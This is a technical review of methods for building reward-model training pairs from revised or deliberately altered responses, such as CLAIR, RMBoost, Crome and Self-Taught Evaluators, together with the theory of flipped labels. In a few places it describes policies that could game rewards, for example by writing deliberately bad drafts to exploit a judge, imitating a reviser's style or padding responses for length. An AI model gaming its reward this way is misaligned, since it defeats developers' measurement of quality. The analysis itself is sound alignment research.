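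The same arithmetic limits a theoretical argument for learning from edits. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) assumes that a user is more likely to change a worse response into a better one than the reverse, by a margin that depends on how much more probable the better one is under an ideal policy. Under this assumption, preferences inferred from edits fit the Bradley-Terry model. Llama-3.1-70B's revisions on BoolQ matched the direction of the assumption, since the model fixed wrong answers at more than six times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. Most of its informative labels would still have been wrong, because few of its initial answers were wrong.

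In most pairs from these four cases, both answers were right or both were wrong. A label favouring the revision in such a pair reflects a difference other than correctness, or no difference.

The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to reconsider the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it the least. Stronger pressure to switch changed more additional answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This suggests that asking a model to improve a response is risky when the response may have nothing wrong with it.

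In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and five language models answer questions and then reconsider their answers. When the task was to guess the star rating behind a film review, revision reduced the average person's squared error by 18% but increased every model's, by between 5% and 29%. On multiple-choice mathematics, the models' accuracy hardly changed. Tao and colleagues conclude that a model's revision is closer to a fresh attempt at the question than to a repair of the old answer. When models revised each other's answers, they tended to improve those from weaker models and worsen those from equal or stronger ones. A developer who wants correct labels is therefore better off using a reviser stronger than the policy.

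Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own mistakes at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and suggests that the stronger model's remaining mistakes lay deeper in its reasoning.

Much of the difficulty in revising a response is finding the fault. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on a thousand hard problems, many open-ended, and graded the answers against checklists. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over five rounds of unaided revision. When the researchers told models which checklist items they had missed, most of the larger ones scored above 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. These results favour counterfactual pairs with a narrow target. The instruction "correct the arrival time" leaves the model much less to find than "improve this answer",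 although the model still needs to know the right time.

Some of the newest results are more encouraging. In *Refining Over Resampling*, repeated revision kept fixing wrong answers and made few right ones wrong. Training can also make a model better at revising. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model when a judge preferred its revision to its first draft. The model could have exploited this by writing bad drafts, so the judge also compared each draft with one from the untrained model. A language-model judge preferred the five trained models' answers to those from prompted critique and revision in 67% to 87% of comparisons. A developer could also use such a judge to check revision pairs, but each label would then partly depend on a labeller again.

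### Does anything else change?

Reber and colleagues devised a test with a known correct answer. They took film reviews that began with a vowel, filled them with typos, and asked GPT-4o to make each one start with a consonant and change nothing else. In one case GPT-4o also corrected every typo, and the review's score from a reward model rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o then rewrote the review to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the whole gain came from correcting the typos. Comparing only the original and the first rewrite would have attributed the gain to the initial consonant.

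A reward model trained on pairs like this can learn the wrong lesson from correct labels. Imagine one that scores a response as

r = a × correctness + b × number of sentences

where both weights start at zero and correctness is 0 or 1. If every revision in the data corrects one error and adds one sentence, each training step raises a and b by the same amount. The finished model values an extra sentence as highly as a correction, so it prefers a wrong answer to a right one that is two sentences shorter. More data of the same kind won't help. The developer needs pairs in which the two features move separately.

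Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting a response, rewriting the result to undo the change, and comparing the two rewrites. Both have passed through GPT-4o, so both have clean spelling. The side effects cancel on average if they are equally likely in both directions and their effects on the score are additive. The team used the method to measure what existing reward models respond to, but a developer could build training pairs in the same way. The first condition is doubtful for edits that change quality, since a model may polish a response more when asked to improve it than when asked to put an error back. Both responses in a pair would also be in the rewriter's prose, which makes them less like what the policy would write.

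### CLAIR and minimal contrast

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), a method that creates preference pairs by having a stronger model revise the policy's response as little as possible. In the experiments, the policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reviser was GPT-4 Turbo, which was prompted to act as a teacher and "minimally improve a student's answer". It was told to reason step by step before writing, to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needed no correction. CLAIR then labels the revision as better than the original.

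To find out whether minimal contrast matters, the team built three other datasets from the same 32,000 prompts:

- In the on-policy judge dataset, Llama wrote two responses and GPT-4 Turbo chose between them.
- In the off-policy judge dataset, both responses and the verdict came from UltraFeedback, an existing collection of other models' answers.
- In the "stronger preferred" dataset, Llama wrote the worse response and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better one from scratch.

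The table shows how similar the paired responses were and the largest gain, in percentage points, that each dataset produced on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test of hard questions with known answers. Token overlap is the number of tokens that the two responses share divided by the number that appear in either. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one response into the other.

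| Dataset | Token overlap | Edit distance | Best gain, June 2024 test | Best gain, August 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43% | 1,108 | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| On-policy judge | 39% | 1,258 | 4.65 | 5.35 |
| Off-policy judge | 18% | 1,203 | 2.70 | 4.80 |
| Stronger preferred | 24% | 1,607 | 2.45 | 5.05 |

CLAIR's pairs were the most similar, but its "minimal" revisions still differed from the original by more than a thousand characters on average. Two independent answers from Llama overlapped almost as much as CLAIR's pairs.

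The 7.65-point gain raised Llama's score from 41.45% to 49.10% and closed 45% of its gap to GPT-4 Turbo. That gain came from the best of 18 checkpoints saved during training, and the average gain over the run was 2.93 points. More than half of the 7.65 points came from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, while accuracy on the MMLU questions, which cover academic subjects, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. On the August version of the test, the four datasets' best results differed by little more than a point. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, the best gain was 7.63 points with the on-policy judge data and 5.08 with CLAIR.

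The comparison between CLAIR and the stronger-preferred data is the most informative because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better response in both. With the same training method, even the best checkpoint trained on the stronger-preferred data scored 1.7 points below the starting score in the June test. The team attributes the difference to contrast, since a revision differs from the original mostly in ways that matter, without the many irrelevant differences of a new answer. This explanation is reasonable, but the revisions also stayed closer to Llama's own text, which could have helped for a different reason.

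### The restaurant example

One of CLAIR's pairs shows that a "minimal" revision can change many things. A user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant the example "A restaurant in Paris" is. Llama's answer says that Paris accounts for "only 2 out of 5 restaurants", then correctly counts three a few lines later. It concludes that the example is highly relevant and ends by asking how the user would rate it.

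GPT-4 Turbo corrects the 2 to a 3, which removes the contradiction. It also adds that three out of five is 60%, drops the closing question, and praises Paris for its "iconic status as a culinary capital". The praise is unrelated to the table and probably comes from the instruction to be more engaging, which requires a change in tone even when the only error is a wrong number.

The label is right, since a correct count matters more than a sentence of flattery. But a reward model trained on the pair could attribute the preference to the count, the percentage, the missing question or the enthusiasm, and enthusiasm is easier to detect than a miscount. If GPT-4 Turbo adds similar flourishes to thousands of other revisions, the reward model will learn to favour them. A true counterfactual version would have changed the 2 to a 3, deleted "only" and kept everything else the same.

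### From policies to reward models

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained policies directly on their pairs and never trained a reward model, so any conclusion about reward models is indirect. The link is closest for DPO, which defines a response's reward from the policy's own probabilities:

r(y) = β ln(probability of y now / probability of y before training)

Here β is a constant, and the DPO loss is −ln sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse)), the same formula used to train a reward model. A model can reduce either loss by learning irrelevant differences between the responses, so the argument for minimal contrast should also apply to DPO.

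CLAIR's best result, however, came from a different objective called APO-zero, which pushes the better response's probability up and the worse one's down:

loss = sigmoid(r(worse)) − sigmoid(r(better))

With DPO, CLAIR's best gain on the June test was 0.55 points, compared with 4.00 for the on-policy judge data, and the two were about level on the August test. Revision pairs therefore had no advantage over ordinary judged pairs under the loss that most resembles reward modelling. These results are also indirect evidence about reward models, because a policy can benefit by becoming more likely to write GPT-4 Turbo's improvements, while a reward model only has to rank them. Direct evidence has to come from methods that train reward models or judges on deliberately altered responses, such as Crome, RMBoost and Self-Taught Evaluators.

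### Would a policy write it?

In every CLAIR pair, the worse response comes from the policy and the better one from a stronger model. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this arrangement in *AIR*. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy on pairs of one response from the policy and one from another model. The trained policy averaged 29.4 on three tests when either response could be the better one, and 23.4 when the policy's own response was always better. When the other model's response was always better, the average was 15.9, a point lower than before training.

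He and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that DPO may have done damage by repeatedly making the policy's own outputs less likely, which wouldn't affect a separate reward model. The second, which would affect one, is that if authorship always predicts the label, the model can learn to recognise the author and ignore quality. Such a reward model could look accurate on held-out revision pairs but help little in reinforcement learning, where it has to rank several responses by the same policy. The policy might even raise its reward just by imitating the reviser's style.

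A revision that copies most of the original response should contain fewer clues about which model wrote it than a new answer does. Some clues remain, since D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that Llama gave low probability to both GPT-4 Turbo's revisions and its independent answers. If the policy revised its own responses instead, the text would stay typical of the policy's writing, but Tao and colleagues' results suggest that fewer of the edits would be improvements.

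The size of the quality gap also matters. When He and colleagues graded responses from 0 to 9, pairs two or three points apart trained better policies than pairs one point apart, and much better policies than pairs four or more points apart. They suggest that small gaps produce noisy labels and large gaps make the comparison too easy. A small edit can still create a large gap in quality, as when changing one character, from 16:05 to 16:15, corrects a wrong answer.

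## Reward models trained on deliberately altered responses

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models trained on pairs containing a deliberately altered response with models trained on ordinary preference data.

A language model first answers a prompt. The software then picks a label, "more preferred" or "less preferred", for a second response. The language model receives the first response, the label and a list of aspects such as completeness and factual accuracy, and writes the second response to be better or worse on some of those aspects. In one example, it rewrites a summary of a Reddit post with worse coverage and accuracy. A labeller then compares the two responses, and the software drops the pair if the labeller disagrees with the chosen label.

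The table compares RMBoost both with ordinary AI labels on two sampled responses and with RLCD, an earlier method that prompts a model once for a good answer and once for a bad one. Google's PaLM 2-L generated the synthetic data for all three methods. Each figure is the percentage of human-labelled test pairs that a small reward model, built on Gemini-Nano-1, ranked correctly.

| Training data | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Summaries |
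|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 63.7 | 79.7 | 74.6 |
| AI labels only | 56.3 | 62.9 | 68.8 |
| RLCD only | 60.2 | 73.4 | 70.7 |
| RMBoost only | 61.3 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| Human and AI labels | 61.3 | 76.2 | 73.8 |
| Human labels and RLCD | 64.1 | 88.7 | 76.6 |
| Human labels and RMBoost | 68.0 | 90.2 | 77.3 |

Mixing ordinary AI labels with the human ones made the reward model worse on all three datasets, while mixing in RMBoost pairs made it better. Two other base models, Gemini-Nano-2 and PaLM 2-XXS, gave the same result on every dataset. With all three base models, reward models trained only on RMBoost pairs were worse than those trained on human data.

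RMBoost's advantage over RLCD is much less certain. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that the team scored each model on only 256 pairs. If so, RMBoost alone beat RLCD alone by three pairs on each of the first two datasets and by two on the third. With Gemini-Nano-2, RLCD alone scored slightly higher on all three.

Nobody measured how many of RMBoost's labels were wrong. The labeller rejected about 25% of RMBoost's pairs and under 5% of RLCD's, but it makes mistakes too. Keeping the rejected pairs lowered the reward model's score by at most 1.2 points, so either many of them were labelled correctly or the wrong labels did little harm. The list of aspects mattered more. Replacing it with general words such as "good" and "bad" lowered accuracy on question answering from 68.0% to 63.7%, no better than with human labels alone.

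Shen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for building pairs. Training on synthetic data is equivalent to training on human-labelled data with a weight on each example, namely the probability that the synthetic method produces the example divided by its probability in the human data. If every weight is 1, there is no distortion. For a first response A and a rewrite B, the weight is

weight = P(label) × P(B | prompt, A, label, instruction) / (P\*(label | prompt, A, B) × P(B | prompt))

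where P\* is the probability that a human would give the same label. The team cancels the two label terms on the grounds that each pair can appear in both orders. Only the difference between rewritten and ordinary text then remains as a source of distortion.

That step is circular, because including both orders balances the labels across the dataset without making each pair's label correct. When a rewrite fails, P\* is close to zero and the weight becomes very large, as also happens when a labeller picks the wrong response. The argument therefore supports built pairs only if rewriters fail less often than labellers choose wrongly.

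### Answering a different question

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) obtained worse responses without asking for bad ones. A model answers an instruction, writes a closely related instruction with a different meaning, and answers that one as well as it can. For the train question, the new instruction might ask about a train that leaves at 15:40. The answer to it could be clear and correct but useless to someone who asked about the 14:50 train.

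The team used about 20,000 such pairs to train a judge that writes a reasoning trace before its verdict. In each round, the current judge wrote 15 traces for each pair, and the team kept one that reached the built-in label, or dropped the pair if none did. They then fine-tuned the original Llama-3-70B-Instruct on these traces to produce the judge for the next round. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five, without any human preference labels. The same procedure with human labels from HelpSteer2 was more accurate after one round, at 85.6%, but peaked at 87.0%.

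Asking a model directly for a bad answer worked less well than altering the instruction, giving 80.7% compared with 83.8%. One likely reason is that a deliberately bad answer is often easy to recognise, whereas the judge has to check a competent answer against the instruction to detect that it answers the wrong question.

The gains varied by RewardBench category. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2% in Chat Hard and from 69.2% to 91.5% in Safety, but only from 78.5% to 81.0% in Reasoning, even though the team had selected reasoning prompts for training. Comparing a response with an answer to a different question teaches a judge to check whether a response fits the request, but gives it much less practice in finding a faulty step in a response that does fit.

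Some of the improvement did not depend on altered responses. A judge trained on right and wrong solutions sampled for GSM8K maths problems still improved its Safety score from 69.2% to 79.4%. Training a judge to write traces that end in correct verdicts seems to help it on subjects it hasn't trained on.

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li et al., 2025) reused 17,588 of these pairs and added 4,141 pairs of right and wrong maths solutions. Its judge, EvalPlanner, writes an evaluation plan after reading only the instruction, then applies the plan to the two responses. The team sampled five plans per instruction and eight executions of each plan, four for each order of the responses. They then used DPO to make traces with correct verdicts more likely than traces with incorrect ones.

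EvalPlanner scored 93.9% on RewardBench, up from 84.0% for the Llama-3.1-70B model it started from. A version trained on just 2,500 maths prompts, with no altered responses, scored 90.5%, about two thirds of the total gain. A version trained to give verdicts without traces scored 86.2%, and one that only imitated correct traces scored 86.8%. Much of the gain therefore came from contrasting good traces with bad ones.

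### Changing one attribute at a time

An answer to a different question can differ from the original in almost every respect. Crome, a method introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025), aims for much narrower edits. It uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to list five attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and then to rewrite responses to raise or lower one attribute while leaving the rest alone. Crome labels upgraded versions as better than the original and degraded versions as worse.

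Srivastava and colleagues call these attributes causal because changing them changes how good the response is. They call length, formatting and similar features spurious when these correlate with human preferences but don't make a response better. The method needs a list of only the causal attributes, which is a practical advantage because nobody can list every superficial cue a reward model might pick up.

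The team started from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, generated roughly ten times as many causal pairs, and kept only those on which a reward model trained on the original data was uncertain or wrong. This filter focuses training on difficult examples, but it also increases the share of failed rewrites. Suppose 5% of the new labels are wrong and the original reward model ranks 80% of pairs in their true order. The reward model disagrees with the label on 19% of all pairs because of its own mistakes and on another 4% because the label is wrong. If the filter keeps only disagreements, about 17% of the remaining labels are wrong. Crome's verification step should remove some failed rewrites, and the final error rate depends heavily on how many it removes.

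### Why the method needs tie pairs

Even narrow edits have side effects, such as making an explanation longer as well as clearer. Crome counters these with tie pairs, two responses that should receive equal scores. To make a tie pair, Crome matches two existing responses with an unrelated question. Neither response answers the question, so neither deserves a higher score for being longer or better formatted.

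In the toy reward model from the discussion of revision pairs, the weights on correctness (a) and on the number of sentences (b) rise together if every revision corrects one error and adds one sentence. Suppose both versions of the train answer are also paired as responses to a question about boiling an egg. Correctness is then 0 for both, so their scores differ only by b. If this pair is labelled a tie, with a soft label of 0.5, its loss is smallest when b = 0. Training on both pairs raises a + b while pulling b back towards zero, so the model ends up relying on correctness. Using an unrelated question also avoids rewriting the answers again, which could have side effects of its own.

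A real reward model can also satisfy the tie by learning to give all off-topic responses the same low score while still rewarding length in on-topic responses. The experiments suggest that the intended effect carries over to on-topic responses at least partly, since every form of tie pair the team tried improved on causal pairs alone. Ties that used unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, which tests whether rankings stay the same after superficial edits such as typos and paraphrases, the best ties came from rewriting the losing response until its content matched the winner's.

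Ties with larger score gaps have more effect on training. If d is the gap between the two scores, the slope of the tie loss is sigmoid(d) − ½, which is zero when the scores are equal, about 0.05 at a gap of 0.2, and about 0.38 at a gap of 2. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relationship for policies trained with DPO and recommends choosing the ties with the largest gaps when computing each tie's full effect is impractical. The recommendation assumes that the ties are genuine. If a rewrite has accidentally changed the content, a large gap may correctly reflect a real difference in quality, and the selection rule will favour that pair.

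The next table gives Crome's results for a conventional reward model built on Gemma-2-9B. The comparison method, RRM, recombines existing questions and responses without rewriting any text.

| Training data | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

With a conventional reward model, RRM achieved most of the gain on RewardBench, and Crome added 2.0 points. Crome's improvement over RRM was concentrated in Safety, where it gained 10.9 points, while it lost 3.3 in Chat Hard. In a second design, where the model reads both responses together and picks one, Crome led RRM by 5.3 points. That lead shrank to 2.6 when the smaller Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini as the rewriter, so the quality of the rewriter matters.

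Crome did slightly worse than the other methods on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which resemble its original training data. A model that stops using a shortcut should lose some accuracy where the shortcut works, so the drop may be a sign that Crome relies less on shortcuts. Wrong labels from failed rewrites could also have caused it.

### Edits made by rule

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the side effects of free rewriting by editing the preferred response with fixed rules. Its software strips out headings and bullet points, cuts repeated sentences, or replaces confident phrases with neutral ones. For maths and code, it applies stricter rules and discards any version that loses a number from the original. The edited response is plainer but should be just as good.

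DynaCF uses these copies as probes. At each training step, the reward model scores the original pair, then scores it again with each plain copy in place of the preferred response. If the gap between the scores changes a lot, the model is probably relying on presentation, and the pair gets a smaller weight in that step:

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Here s is the average change in the gap, plus a penalty for copies that reverse the preference. Suppose the original gap is 1.2 and two copies give gaps of 1.0 and 0.8. The average change is 0.3, so the weight is 0.7. If the copies give 0.6 and 0.2 instead, the average change is 0.8 and the weight falls to 0.2.

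The team trained reward models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on RM-Bench. In its Hard section, the better response has the plainer style. A 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary training scored 41.3% on this section, worse than guessing, and DynaCF raised the score to 50.0%. Accuracy on the Easy section, where style favours the right answer, barely changed. The model's overall score rose from 69.0% to 73.1%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 72.2% to 74.2%. The method required 12% to 13% more computation.

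Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained on the plain copies, labeling each one as better than the rejected response. The score fell as they gave these extra pairs more weight, from 73.1% to 71.8% at the highest weight. This isn't evidence against tie pairs, because the experiment did not train the model to score an original and its plain copy equally.

The timing of the weight calculation made a large difference. When the team calculated all the weights before training, the overall score was 66.4%, below that of ordinary training. An untrained reward model hasn't learned the shortcuts that the probes are meant to detect.

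DynaCF's rule-based edits are predictable, but they cover only length, formatting, repetition and tone. They can't detect other biases in a reward model, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user. They also can't correct or introduce an arithmetic error, so the method adds no new examples of good and bad content. The probes alter only preferred responses. The experiments show that rule-made probes are useful, but they don't show that rules work better than a language model because they didn't include edits written by one.

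Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, take a much less restricted approach, using the reward model to guide the writing. To get good responses with undeservedly low scores, they have a policy trained on good responses propose likely next tokens, then pick those that lower the reward. To get bad responses with high scores, they use a policy trained on flipped labels and pick tokens that raise the reward. They applied this method to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss and added the failures they found to the dataset, enlarging it by about 10%.

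On average, the new reward models were more robust to padding, repetition and misspellings than RRM, which used about eight times as much data as the original set. Their accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. The main danger is that the labels may be wrong, because steering a response towards a low score can actually make it worse. This is more likely when the reward model is more accurate. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people relabel these responses, but they trained on them without doing so.

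### Can the model tell which response is the rewrite?

When preference pairs are made by editing one response, a reward model can look accurate by learning to recognise edited text. Let u be the share of pairs in which the edited response is better. A model that detects every edit but ignores quality can correctly rank a share of pairs equal to the larger of u and 1 − u. In Self-Taught Evaluators, the altered response is always the rejected one, so this model would score 100% on the training pairs. RMBoost and Crome include both improved and damaged responses, and if there are equal numbers of each, the model would do no better than guessing.

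Balancing improved and damaged responses doesn't remove every clue to the label, because the two kinds of edit may leave different marks. An improved answer might gain a closing summary, for example, while a damaged one loses a paragraph. In RMBoost's question-answering data, the preferred response was usually the longer one. Human-labelled pairs showed a similar pattern, so a test on human data might not reveal that a reward model had learned to prefer longer responses.

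Benchmarks can share these clues with the training data. RewardBench's Chat Hard category takes many of its pairs from LLMBar, a test in which the losing response often answers a different but similar instruction. The Self-Taught pairs were made in almost the same way, and the Self-Taught judge improved most on Chat Hard. Noticing that a response answers the wrong question is a real skill, but the 25-point gain is little evidence of how well the judge handles responses that fail in other ways.

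The gains appear smaller in tests with ordinary responses. The Self-Taught judge's agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. Noise in the human labels may have left little room for improvement, since GPT-4 reached just 79.1%. Saha and colleagues provide a broader comparison, using a later Self-Taught model that scores 90.0% on RewardBench.

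| Test | Llama-3.1-70B | Self-Taught | EvalPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.0 | 90.0 | 93.9 |
| RM-Bench | 64.9 | 73.6 | 80.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 44.4 | 46.8 | 56.6 |
| JudgeBench | 50.3 | 48.3 | 50.9 |

On the last three tests, a judge gets credit only if it picks the right response in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. In FollowBenchEval, both responses come from the same small model, and only one meets all the constraints in the prompt. JudgeBench contains GPT-4o's answers to hard questions. Neither test uses responses rewritten to be worse, and on both the Self-Taught judge was within a few points of plain Llama. EvalPlanner did clearly better than Llama on FollowBenchEval but no better on JudgeBench. A version built on the newer Llama-3.3 did improve on JudgeBench, from 48.6% to 56.6%, so a stronger starting model may learn more from the same pairs.

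Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome on unedited text. Gemma-2-9B wrote several responses to each harmful prompt, and a reward model picked one. With two responses per prompt, the chosen response was harmful for about 32% of prompts, whichever reward model was used. With 32 responses, the rate rose to 39.4% for Crome, 41.7% for RRM and 42.1% for the model trained on the original pairs, so Crome's advantage extended to unedited text.

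None of these results directly measures whether a reward model recognises edits. A direct test could have a language model rephrase responses without changing their quality, then check whether the reward model consistently favours the originals or the rephrased versions. Reber and colleagues' double rewriting could separate the effect of rewriting from that of a real change in content.

An even simpler check for the Self-Taught pairs is to train a model on the responses without the instructions. Both responses in a pair are meant to be good answers to some instruction, so there should be almost no legitimate way to tell which is worse from the responses alone. If the model still ranked new pairs correctly well over 50% of the time, it would be using features of the text that have nothing to do with answering the question.

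## What theory says about wrong labels

A failed rewrite and a labeller's mistake both produce a pair in which the worse response is labelled as better. The harm depends more on which pairs are mislabelled than on how many.

### Random flips

Suppose a careful judge would prefer response A to response B with probability p, and each label then flips with probability ε, whatever the pair. A label for A can arise in two ways. Either the judge prefers A and the label survives, or the judge prefers B and the label flips:

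p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The fitted score gap, ln(p / (1 − p)), therefore falls from 2.2 to about 1.05. The order survives, because

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

and the factor 1 − 2ε is positive for any ε below one half. At exactly one half, every comparison looks like a coin toss.

Flipped labels shrink large score gaps the most, proportionally. When ε is 0.2, a response that every judge prefers is labeled the winner only 80% of the time, so no fitted gap can exceed ln 4, or about 1.4. A gap of 0.4 shrinks by two fifths, and a gap of 4.6 by about 70%. The shrunken gaps are also no longer additive. If A leads B by 2.2 and B leads C by 2.2, then A should lead C by 4.4. With 20% flips, the three fitted gaps would be 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. No set of scores produces all three, so the reward model can only approximate them.

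A policy trained on these scores moves in the right direction but not far enough. The policy that maximises reward minus the usual drift penalty multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, a gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds by 9, but a gap of 1.05 multiplies them by only 2.8. A developer can partly make up for this by lowering β.

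### Flips that follow a feature

Now take a labeller that favours length. It makes no mistakes when the better response is the longer one, but flips 60% of the labels when the better response is shorter. For a pair of the second kind with p = 0.9,

p′ = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

The fitted gap is −0.32, so the reward model ranks the worse response higher.

If the better response is shorter in half of all pairs, this labeller flips 30% of labels overall. Random flips at the same rate would give p′ = 0.66 and leave every pair in the right order. We therefore can't tell from the overall error rate whether a set of labels is usable.

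In a toy reward model, the score is a × quality + b × length, and the two responses in each pair differ by one unit of each. When the better response is longer, fitting the labels requires a + b = 2.2, and when it is shorter, a − b = −0.32. The solution is a = 0.94 and b = 1.26, so an extra unit of length raises the score more than an extra unit of quality.

More data makes this error more certain. In 100 comparisons where the better response is shorter, there is roughly a one-in-twenty chance that most labels are correct. In 10,000 such comparisons the chance is practically zero, because the share of correct labels tends to get closer to 42% as the number of comparisons grows.

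Keeping the flip rate below one half on every pair isn't enough to make the reward model safe to train a policy against. If the labeller flipped only 30% of the labels on pairs with a shorter, better response, the weights would be a = 1.43 and b = 0.77. The model would then order all the training pairs correctly, but it would still prefer a response that was one unit worse and two units longer, and a policy can easily learn to write longer responses.

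*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines feature-dependent noise as a function that gives each pair its own probability of a flipped label. There is good evidence that language models' errors depend on features of the responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which tested reward models and language-model evaluators on counterfactual pairs, reports an 89.5% preference for structured responses and a 60.1% preference for verbose ones. A preference for structure is an error only where people don't share it, but for vagueness and jargon, the models' preferences differed from people's on more than half of the pairs.

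Position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first, is less harmful if the developer randomises the order. Suppose a labeller errs on 30% of pairs when the worse response comes first and on 10% when it comes second. In random order, each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, regardless of what the responses contain. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this result. But if the policy's own response always comes first, the same bias favours the policy's writing.

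### Correcting for a known flip rate

When ε is known and constant, a developer can undo the damage on average. Solving the first equation for p gives

p = (p′ − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

and 0.54 / 0.6 returns the original 0.9. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build the same inversion into the training loss, both for DPO and for reward models:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(recorded label) − ε × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

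The denominator comes from averaging the numerator over the label flips. Here L is the loss on the true label and L′ is the loss on its opposite. The recorded label is true with probability 1 − ε, and the numerator is then (1 − ε)L − εL′. It is flipped with probability ε, and the numerator is then (1 − ε)L′ − εL. In the average, the L′ terms cancel and the coefficient of L is (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves the clean loss.

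In effect, the correction replaces labels of 1 and 0 with more extreme values. At ε = 0.2 they become 1.33 and −0.33, and if 74% of labels favour A, their average is 0.9. Label smoothing does the opposite. With α = 0.2 it lowers the average from 0.74 to 0.64, which shrinks the gap further. Clamping has a similar effect.

The correction increases variance. As ε approaches one half, p′ becomes nearly the same for a strong preference and a tie, so the correction has to magnify a small difference and magnifies the sampling error with it. The last column of the table uses Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' estimate that a noisy dataset must be about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as large as a clean one to guarantee equally good results.

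| Flip rate | Value of a label for A | Value of a label for B | Error in p from a 1-point error in p′ | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.25 points | 1.6 times |
| 0.20 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.7 points | 2.8 times |
| 0.40 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 5 points | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 10 points | 100 times |

Another method builds the flips into the model's prediction, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that people sometimes choose at random. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use a loss that equals, up to a constant,

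loss = −ln[(1 − ε) sigmoid(d) + ε sigmoid(−d)]

where d is the score of the recorded winner minus the score of the recorded loser. The ordinary loss pulls hardest on pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label. With this loss the pull fades to nothing on such pairs, as if the label were probably a flip. This protects a good reward model from bad labels, but a model that has already learned to favour length could ignore correct labels in the same way.

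Wang and colleagues also prove that guessing too high a flip rate does no harm, which matters because nobody knows the true rate. But their proof assumes that the true preference is always certain (p = 1). When people disagree, the reward model still ranks the answers correctly but becomes overconfident. Suppose no labels flip and the developer assumes a flip rate of 0.2. If 60% of people prefer A, the fitted preference is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 67%. If 90% prefer A, the loss has no finite optimum, because the model can predict that at most 80% of labels favor A, and training keeps widening the reward gap between A and B to approach that limit.

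### When the flip rate depends on the pair

Correcting the length-biased labeller's labels with a single flip rate makes its errors worse. Its overall flip rate is 30%, so for a pair whose better response is shorter, the correction gives (0.42 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.3, and the fitted gap moves from −0.32 to −0.85. For a pair whose better response is longer, the formula gives 1.5, which is not a valid probability. The correction multiplies each probability's distance from one half by 2.5, even when the probability is on the wrong side of one half.

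Using the right flip rate for each pair would solve the problem. With ε = 0.6, the calculation is (0.42 − 0.6) / (−0.2) = 0.9, and the negative denominator restores the correct order. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy using a flip rate estimated for each pair. A pair with an estimated rate of one half has no influence on training, and above one half the direction of the update can reverse. In a simulation where 40% of labels flipped according to features of the pair, a small model trained with a single-rate correction ranked 47.7% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for plain DPO and 70.8% for the paper's method.

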